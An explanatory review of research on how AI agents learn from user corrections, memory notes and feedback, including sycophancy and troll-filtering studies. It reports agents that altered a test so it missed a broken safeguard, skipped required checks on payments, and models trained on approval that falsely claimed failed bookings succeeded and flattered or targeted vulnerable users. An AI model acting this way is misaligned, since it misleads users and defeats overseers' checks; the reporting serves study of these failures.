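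Learning preferences seems more likely than learning task-specific facts to help with the long tail, because a user may express the same preference while asking for something different every time. In another experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a single model on three preferences in turn, such as leaving out filler praise, using 500 interactions with varied requests for each. When tested on 256 requests it had not trained on, the model followed each new preference without losing the earlier ones. No comparable experiment shows that a model can learn from a single conversation among 50,000 how one player wants a moat dug.

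## Using a correction without retraining

One player's remark about a moat is too little data to train a model on, and developers rarely, if ever, update a released model's weights. While the weights are fixed, the agent can use the remark only in the current conversation or by saving it as a note in an external memory.

A correction in the conversation comes with its full context, including the request and the faulty attempt, but the agent loses it when the conversation ends. A written note remains available afterward but omits most of that context. The agent also has to find the note at the right moment, judge whether it applies, and act on it.

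### Models that repeat their mistakes

Language models do not always use a correction that is in their context. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and a teacher commented on each failed attempt. All four models still left many problems unsolved after several rounds of comments. GPT-5 made better use of the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where their first attempts were about equally good. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better.

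In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly assumed that the solution to an equation shrinks towards zero. When the teacher pointed to that assumption, the model repeated its answer. After a second, more detailed hint, it gave the same answer without any reasoning. The researchers describe this as a lack of "in-context plasticity", but they base that explanation on a handful of examples.

A model can also misjudge what a correction applies to. When a user replied "be concise" to a long explanation, one commercial model said it would keep its future replies short but didn't change the explanation. Another rewrote the explanation, which is almost certainly what the user wanted.

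### Practice with a better-informed teacher

Klissarov and colleagues treat the use of feedback as a skill that a model can practise before its release. They turn ordinary problems with known answers into conversations between a student, which is the model in training, and a teacher:

1. The student attempts the problem.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
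3. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation together with the correct solution or the results of software tests. It then writes feedback, with instructions not to give the answer away.
4. The student tries again. If it has not succeeded by the last permitted turn, it earns 0.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write what it wrote in successful conversations.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it needs better information than the student, not greater ability. Users are often in a similar position, since they may know what they want without being able to do the task. But they rarely have the full solution.

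Step 5 changes the weights, but it trains the model to use feedback in general. A user can then correct the released model without further training.

If the teacher gave answers away, the student would only learn to copy, so the researchers searched the teacher's messages for the solution and had a language model judge whether the messages revealed it. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. They do not measure how much a strong hint contributed to the student's solution.

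After training on mathematics conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different set of hard mathematics problems when a teacher commented on both models' mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers brought only a slight improvement. The table shows how well the mathematics training carried over to other subjects with the same kind of feedback.

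| Test | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was seven points, but two thirds of it came from the language puzzles. On ten other tasks with no teacher, such as poker and maze navigation, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7. Maze navigation improved from 75.0 to 87.5, while code editing fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

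A student that had also learned to predict the teacher's critiques did better with its own critiques than with the informed teacher's. Self-criticism is useful for problems with a checkable answer, but an agent cannot use it to discover a player's preferences, such as where to leave a gap in a moat.

Every teacher in these experiments was a language model with access to the truth. A student that learns to follow such a teacher might also accept wrong corrections more readily, and the researchers leave that question open.

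### Learning to seek feedback

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used the same kind of training and examined more closely how it changes a conversation. The two projects share several researchers, a model and a set of mathematics problems, so their results do not independently confirm each other. "Social meta-learning" is a term from research on children, who are thought to learn how to learn from other people. Here the model learns from the teacher within each conversation, and training across many conversations improves its ability to do so.

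The researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, with at most four turns per conversation. In tests, it kept benefiting from feedback for up to ten turns. Training on mathematics improved its use of feedback in programming, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more helpful feedback during tests, but using one in training made little difference.

Cook and colleagues then tested the model with a simulated "lazy user", who revealed a problem one piece at a time. Nothing in its training had looked like this, because every training problem was complete from the start. These are its scores on the mathematics part:

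| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Receiving the problem in pieces cost the original model 29 points, and training on conversations won back about seven of them.

The model was slow to learn to ask questions with this training, so the researchers added an earlier stage called Q-priming. They took practice conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, mostly near the start. The chance of a replacement was 75% on the first turn and fell to 32% by the fourth. To make the questions useful, they showed the model the correct solution while it wrote them. The model first imitated these conversations and then went through reinforcement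 learning, where each extra turn reduced the reward for a success by 30%. With the lazy user, the resulting model was over five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

### Notes from a bank's help desk

None of this training helps the model remember a correction in its next conversation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether a memory system does. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the system they used.

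Their agent served simulated customers of a bank and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted all 97 tasks once, then repeated the full set three more times. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended in the correct state. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote notes that it could search later.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no memory. In the second, it learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. In the third, it also received a correction after each failure, listing all the actions it should have taken.

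| Measure | No memory | Success or failure only | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, average success | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, average success | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once | 40 | not tested | 62 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large retained what it learned from corrections less reliably than what it worked out for itself. After solving a task, it solved the same task again in the next round 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with success signals alone, compared with 61% without a memory.

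The notes helped when a task was repeated, but apparently not with new tasks. By the end of the first round, the memory held notes from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without a memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the bank tasks have little in common, each depending on its own rule. Many rare, one-off requests would also have too little in common for notes on one to help with another.

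A program with access to the right answer produced every verdict and correction, whereas feedback at a real help desk may be late, missing or wrong. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

### The life of one note

A user-defined command runs when someone types its name. A note has no such trigger, so the agent has to work out from each request whether the note applies, and it can get this wrong.

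A player asks a Minecraft assistant to dig a moat round the chicken farm, and the assistant digs straight through the path to the door. "No, leave a gap at the path or I can't get in," the player types. The assistant repairs the path and writes a note. In the format that Tablan and colleagues used, a note has a title, a rule with a WHEN part and a THEN part, and a question that a later agent might search for:

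- **Title:** gaps in barriers
- **Rule:** WHEN the player wants a barrier round something, THEN leave a gap where a path crosses it.
- **Question:** how should I build a barrier round something?

A week later the player asks for a fence round the sheep pen. The assistant searches its memory for notes close in meaning to the request, finds this one and leaves a gap without the player having to explain again.

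The player next asks for a wall round the lava pool. This request is just as similar to the stored question, so the assistant retrieves the note and leaves a gap at the path. The player walks through the gap into the lava and says, "No gaps! It's there to keep people out." The search worked as designed, but the note's WHEN part was too broad. It covered every barrier, when the player had been talking about a place they needed to enter.

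Deleting the note would lose the lesson about the sheep pen. Adding a second note would leave two rules that contradict each other whenever someone asks for a barrier. Tablan and his co-workers instruct their agent to merge such rules into one with branches. Here that would give:

When the player wants a barrier around a building or pen, the agent should leave a gap at each path. A barrier around a danger such as lava should have no gaps.

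They also require each condition to be something the agent can observe. "If the player wants to get in" would not qualify, because the assistant would have to guess what the player wants. The revised rule still doesn't cover a treasure vault, so the assistant should ask in that case.

### Why the condition matters

In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a note loses the condition under which it applies. Their agent stores a correction only after a program has confirmed that it works. Suppose the agent searches a database for people "at least 18" but writes age > 18, which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. The stored correction is to use ≥ instead. A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks almost identical, but applying the correction would make that query wrong.

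On look-alike tasks of this kind, the memory made things worse 11.8% of the time. When Pu and colleagues removed the stored conditions, this rose to 34.2%. In another test, they shuffled the notes so that each was still correct for its original situation but was given for the wrong task. One agent gained 18.5 points with properly matched notes and lost 1.1 points with shuffled ones.

Agents that write their own notes often leave out when a correction applies. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A language model judged 93.0% of the 599 notes the agents wrote to be broader than the instruction. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

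The researchers then gave agents these notes during simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, compared with under 1% without a memory. Part of the problem was how agents applied what they read. When Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the original conversation instead of a note, they still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases, even though the conversation showed that the user had been talking about a small chore.

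In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, giving agents whole conversations was much safer than giving them their own notes. Agents first repaired outdated software tests for code that was correct. They then faced a correct test and code with a broken safeguard. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 in 82.3% of cases altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 0.8% with the original conversations and 3.2% with no memory. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring out harm, so the rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

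When an agent has saved a wrong claim in its notes, telling it that the claim is wrong may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared ways of undoing such a claim. With one agent, failures on later tasks in the same field fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user had the agent edit its notes. A user who corrects an agent should therefore check that the note has changed.

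### Lessons on tasks the agent has not seen

For long-tailed tasks, a memory is most valuable if feedback on one task helps with another. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 11 existing datasets, which include legal work, research ideas and creative writing. A language model played the user and commented on the system's answers to four fifths of the tasks. The researchers then tested the system on the rest.

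In one study, none of three purpose-built memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) consistently did better than plain retrieval, which stores past conversations unprocessed and searches them. Having some kind of memory usually helped, but on tasks that called for a long text from a short request, the model did best with no memory. Results also fluctuated as feedback accumulated, especially in law and academic work.

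The researchers suggest that these systems store everything as facts to recall later. A complaint about an answer is different because it describes how well an approach worked. The systems had also been tuned for questions about long conversations, and they did outperform simple keyword retrieval on one dataset of such questions. All the systems ran on fairly small models, so a stronger model might write better notes.

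These results and the experiment on software tests are a reason to keep the original conversation, or at least a link to it, with any note. The note is quicker to read, but the agent may need the conversation to tell whether the note applies.

Zhou and colleagues found that their coding agents often ignored the rules in their memory. They got better results on new tasks with a more elaborate system, TellOnce, which compares each correction with its existing rules, then revises, replaces or adds a rule. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. Where it can, it also prepares a check for each rule, tests the check on invented examples, and later runs it on the agent's work.

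After a period of corrections from simulated users, the researchers froze the rules and set new tasks. The table shows how often agents violated a user's preference on one benchmark, ClawArena.

| Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Best competing system | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| TellOnce, relevant rules as text only | 55.5% | 84.7% |
| TellOnce with checks | 39.2% | 68.8% |

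Preferences therefore carried over to new tasks, though far from reliably. For Haiku, most of the improvement came from checking. Advice on doing the work better carried over much less. After learning from 60 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on its first attempts at new ones, compared with 37.0 without a memory.

### Notes compared with new weights

A developer who has collected corrections can store them as notes or train the model on them.

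| | Notes in a memory | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Adding a note is cheap, but later tasks need extra searching, reading and checking | Each update needs training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety tests |
| Reversibility | Someone can edit or delete a single note | Developers can restore an earlier version, which also discards everything learned since |
| Inspectability | Anyone with access can read the notes | Developers have to infer what the model learned from its behaviour |
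| Generalisation | Depends on the wording, the search and the model's judgement | Can affect requests that nobody connected with the correction, including other users' |

The time and computation needed to keep and use notes vary a lot. MemoryOS mostly took more than 17 seconds per case to file its information. The agents that Pu's group tested used 7.7% to 42.0% fewer tokens with a memory than without one, although this excludes training the component that chose which note to use.

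Editing also left most of the saved claims in place in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, where about three quarters were still in the notes after two turns of editing, even though failures had fallen. Developers cannot reliably predict what an agent will do with a note by reading it. Liang's group found that notes rated as broader did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions, so developers need to test an agent's behaviour with its notes as well as read them.

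A company that changes models would have to repeat any training, but it can keep its notes, because notes written by one model can help another. When Mistral Large used the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written about the bank tasks, it succeeded 28.9% of the time, compared with 17.0% with its own notes. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%.

Generalisation is the hardest of the four to compare, because none of these groups reports training a model on the same corrections that it stored as notes. Notes are less useful in unfamiliar settings. The agent in *COUNTERMEM* succeeded on 67.4% of new requests in a familiar setting, such as the same database, and 52.6% in an unfamiliar one. Training on users' messages has sometimes improved performance in subjects the feedback didn't cover, but it needed thousands of conversations.

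Given that difference in scale, the player's wish about the moat is better stored as a note, because it applies to one person and may change next week. Training suits abilities that every user needs, such as using a correction. A model that has practised with a teacher might also follow its notes better, but neither DeepMind study tested this.

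## Telling useful feedback from misleading feedback

An agent that stores a correction also stores any mistake in it. The player who complained about the moat could see that it blocked the path, but feedback is often less reliable than that. People can be mistaken, vague, silent or hostile. They can also want things that most other users don't, or be pleased with a bad result. The agent has to decide which feedback to trust, usually without knowing the right answer.

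### Mistaken, silent and unusual users

People usually know what they want better than an agent does, but they can be wrong about facts, and models often give in to them when they are. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which challenging a model's answer ("Are you sure?") made all ten models do worse. In another experiment, casually worded objections swayed models more than formal critiques did, even when the objections gave no justification. In a conversation log, giving in to a mistaken user looks much like accepting a valid correction, so training on the log could make the mistake permanent.

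People give no feedback more often than they give wrong feedback. Most follow-up messages to chatbots contain no opinion of the previous answer, and even paid workers left many of the building assistant's misreadings unreported. Peng and colleagues inferred some approval from neutral messages by counting a message as mildly positive if it closely resembled one with positive feedback no more than two turns away.

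Software also misses feedback that people give. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the feedback in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini look for it. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Feedback also comes from an unrepresentative sample of requests. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones. Those that led to praise were unusually clear and challenging in WildChat, but unusually poor in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare anonymous models. Many of those LMSYS users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did. A developer who trained on praise from both collections would be rewarding very different behaviors.

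### Does feedback add anything?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the request, the poor answer and the complaint, and the other from the request alone. A reward model then compared the two. On LMSYS conversations, the replacement based on the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was not.

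They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. The table shows results for WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions scored out of 10. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, and its scores can be negative.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
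|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions, but did worse than writing new answers on the harder WildBench requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that these requests are already detailed and clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the written instructions less closely. They conclude that users' feedback is a noisy training signal.

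Don-Yehiya and colleagues challenged this conclusion in September 2026. They asked whether feedback helps a model fix problems it would not fix by itself. In one experiment, a language model inserted a single error into each of 2,000 answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, it might change a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. It also wrote a short complaint in the style of a user. The other experiment used 1,000 real complaints, excluding those that reflected only one person's taste.

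A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
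| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

The large model fixed most planted errors without feedback, so much of the feedback it received was redundant. But feedback resolved about two thirds of the errors that remained. The small model gained more percentage points because it had more errors left to fix.

Complaints helped more when they were more specific. Explaining how to fix a planted error raised the large model's success rate by 9 points and the small model's by 32. Naming only the problem raised the rates by 6 and 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised them by 3 and 10.

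Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason to doubt comparisons like the one with the reward model. They selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. For real complaints, it chose the fixed answer 34% of the time when the large model had written the revisions and 54% when the small one had. It seemed to favour stylistic polish, which was more common in revisions made without feedback. Judges also did worse on errors they could not repair without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair alone and 72.2% for errors it could repair only with feedback.

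The study's evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. The right answer was known for planted errors, and human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. The check also scored whether a revision did what the complaint requested, which favours a model that has read the complaint. And the model that wrote the complaints about planted errors had exact information about what was wrong. The study therefore shows that accurate feedback is useful, but it doesn't measure how much real feedback is accurate.

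Both groups found that automatic judges tend to favour answers a strong model writes without feedback, and that such a model can make much of the improvement on its own, but they disagree about the cause. A biased judge could explain the 48% and 19% in the earlier study, especially as its reward model often could not see what the user had wanted. It explains the WildBench results less well, because those requests included no complaint that the judge could have missed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training too, but did not train any models. So far, there is good evidence for using a clear complaint to fix the answer it refers to, but only mixed evidence for training on complaints in bulk.

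### A small model that learns overnight

Errors in feedback can also build up when a model retrains repeatedly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score on 50 separate shopping tasks started at about 13 out of 100.

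When the true outcome was used to judge the model's attempts, the score rose to 62 within a week and was still 61 at the end of a year-long run. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model read the user's words as well did not prevent the decline, and in five year-long runs of that version, the average score ended at 5.

Kongsilp then built a separate model to interpret users' reactions. Its weights stayed fixed, so the shopping model could not change how it was judged. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The second was tested with users who were sometimes polite about failures, such as one who said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without a purchase. It misread some of these remarks as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, having trained on one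 to three failures misread as approval.

The third version asks two questions:

1. Is the reaction a clear verdict on the result? Thanks for trying, sarcasm, settling for something and silence do not count.
2. If it is, how good was the result?

An attempt becomes a lesson only if the reader is confident about both answers. On recorded reactions, this requirement cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of plain acceptances that the reader recognised from 70% to 59%. The table shows average scores over five runs with the more realistic users. The second version was tested in a separate experiment.

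| What chose the lessons | Day 14 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Second version of the reader | 22.5 | Not tested |
| Third version, with two questions | 45.1 | 14.7 |

With the third version, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. The other four runs' scores then fell, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. These runs had only about two lessons a day, versus 20 or more in runs judged by the true outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to two lessons a day.

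The collapses seem easier to explain given what the model was learning. At first it completed a purchase in only 19% of tasks. After two weeks of feedback based on the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to press the buy button, and a little training that taught it to give up could undo that. More complex skills in larger models may not be so fragile. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the third version after seeing how the second had failed with these same users.

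The filter did not help when users could not see the outcome. In simulated customer service, a customer could thank the agent for a cancellation that had never gone through. The reader correctly recognised that these customers were satisfied, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%.

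### How approval teaches flattery

Kongsilp's customers were thankful for failures that the agent had not tried to hide. Training on approval can also teach a model to hide them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see:

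1. The model's replies vary. Some admit the error, while others claim success or avoid the subject.
2. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when they hear about the error, and a thumbs-up when they believe they have a ticket.
3. Training makes the highly rated replies more likely.
4. The next round starts from the new model, which avoids the truth more often.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, to agree with extreme political views, and to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice in conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful advice, while still advising the others appropriately.

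Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour, with the trained models scoring no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce this behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a language model to filter out problematic training conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

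A milder version happened in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

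Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's own tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the positive response from users. User approval thus contributed to the problem both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model.

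A controlled test with real users supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. Versions that gave these reactions more weight in training earned more of them, but the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. It had probably learned that people leave reactions when they say goodbye, as users of Meta's chat characters did when they gave thumbs-ups.

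People may not notice that flattery harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted models that validated them, even though the validation worsened their judgement. Researchers still disagree about how much of current models' flattery comes from training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer under pressure, is misleading. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it held the answer weakly, and later training mostly affects how firmly it holds its answers.

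### Hostile users

Some people give bad feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, found that 31% of people's messages in a sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations were of poor quality, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. Careless players did little harm in the LIGHT game, though inconsistent ones hindered SHRDLURN's pragmatic listener. Deliberately false feedback is worse because its errors all bias learning in the same direction.

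Ju and colleagues tested defences on a simple task, in which a model learns from users' labels whether a message is safe or offensive. Half of the simulated users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls. Each user contributed about ten messages. The best filter works in four steps:

1. Divide the messages into groups, and train a classifier on all but one group.
2. Use it to predict the labels in the remaining group, and repeat until every message has a prediction.
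3. Remove all messages from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, remove individual messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The last column is for trolls who sent only hard-to-recognise offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

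| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls with disguised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's other messages provide useful evidence, because someone who lies once is likely to lie again. But removing everything from a suspicious user also discards their honest labels, so the combined filter worked best. Against disguised messages, all three filters did more harm than good. The classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so its labels often matched the trolls' labels.

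Ju and colleagues also looked for poor messages in 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, and again found that considering each user's other messages helped. They tested only detection and did not retrain the chatbot or follow the effects over several rounds.

### Which defences work

Checking feedback against outcomes has the strongest measured effect. It kept Kongsilp's shopping model at a high level for a year, and it can catch failures that users cannot see. But the successes an agent learns from can be unevenly spread across tasks. In the customer-service experiment, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when it learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of those conversations concerned airlines, where the model was already relatively good. Its success rate there rose from 28% to 35%, but in telecoms, which it never practised,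 it fell from 32% to 10%. Each figure comes from only three runs. If this happens elsewhere, an agent that learns from its successes will get better at common requests and worse at rare ones, unless developers balance the examples.

Testing a model on held-out tasks before release helps find faults that developers have thought of. Such tests showed that Kongsilp's model was getting worse, but neither OpenAI's tests nor the standard ones that Williams and colleagues used reliably detected the behaviour that models had learned from approval. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and treat it as a reason to block a release. It has not reported how many faults the new checks catch.

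The evidence for human review is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not show up in the numbers, but one case does not show how often reviewers are right. Review is also difficult when answers are long. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted people to compare pairs of revisions, but dropped the plan because small details were hard to track and the topics required too much specialist knowledge.

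None of these studies measured agreement among users as a separate filter, but in theory it should work well for common requests. If each user is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three reports is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. In the invented log of requests to a building assistant, developers could compare many opinions about houses, but they had only one opinion on each request that came in once.

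Developers could group similar requests, such as those for moats, fences and walls, but they would have to decide which requests are similar enough. For example, a rule about gaps that suits a sheep pen is dangerous around a lava pool. Users may also disagree because they want different things, as when five people taught a robot three meanings of "pack". When nobody can see the outcome, as in the customer-service experiment, people can be wrong even if they all agree.

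A filter based on agreement may remove good feedback about rare requests. The filter that Ju and colleagues built comes close to measuring agreement, because its classifier learns mostly from other people's labels. Against ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the messages it removed had correct labels. A classifier trained on nothing similar to an unusual request can treat that request's correct label as a mistake.

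Trust in individual users is more promising here, because a person's record on common requests can provide evidence about a rare one. Ju and colleagues tested a softer filter that uses

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages.

Trust in a message is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, and α sets the balance between this and the average for the user's other labels. Suppose the classifier assigns an unusual label a probability of only 0.3, but the user's other labels average 0.9. With α at 0.5, the message scores 0.6 and passes a threshold of 0.5, which it would fail on the classifier's probability for that label alone. This filter reduced the error from ordinary trolls to 15%, but it did not help against disguised messages. For rare requests, it would make sense to give more weight to the user's record, since the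 classifier is least reliable there. A new user has no record, however, so the agent may have to ask a question or apply the lesson only to that user's requests until there is more evidence.
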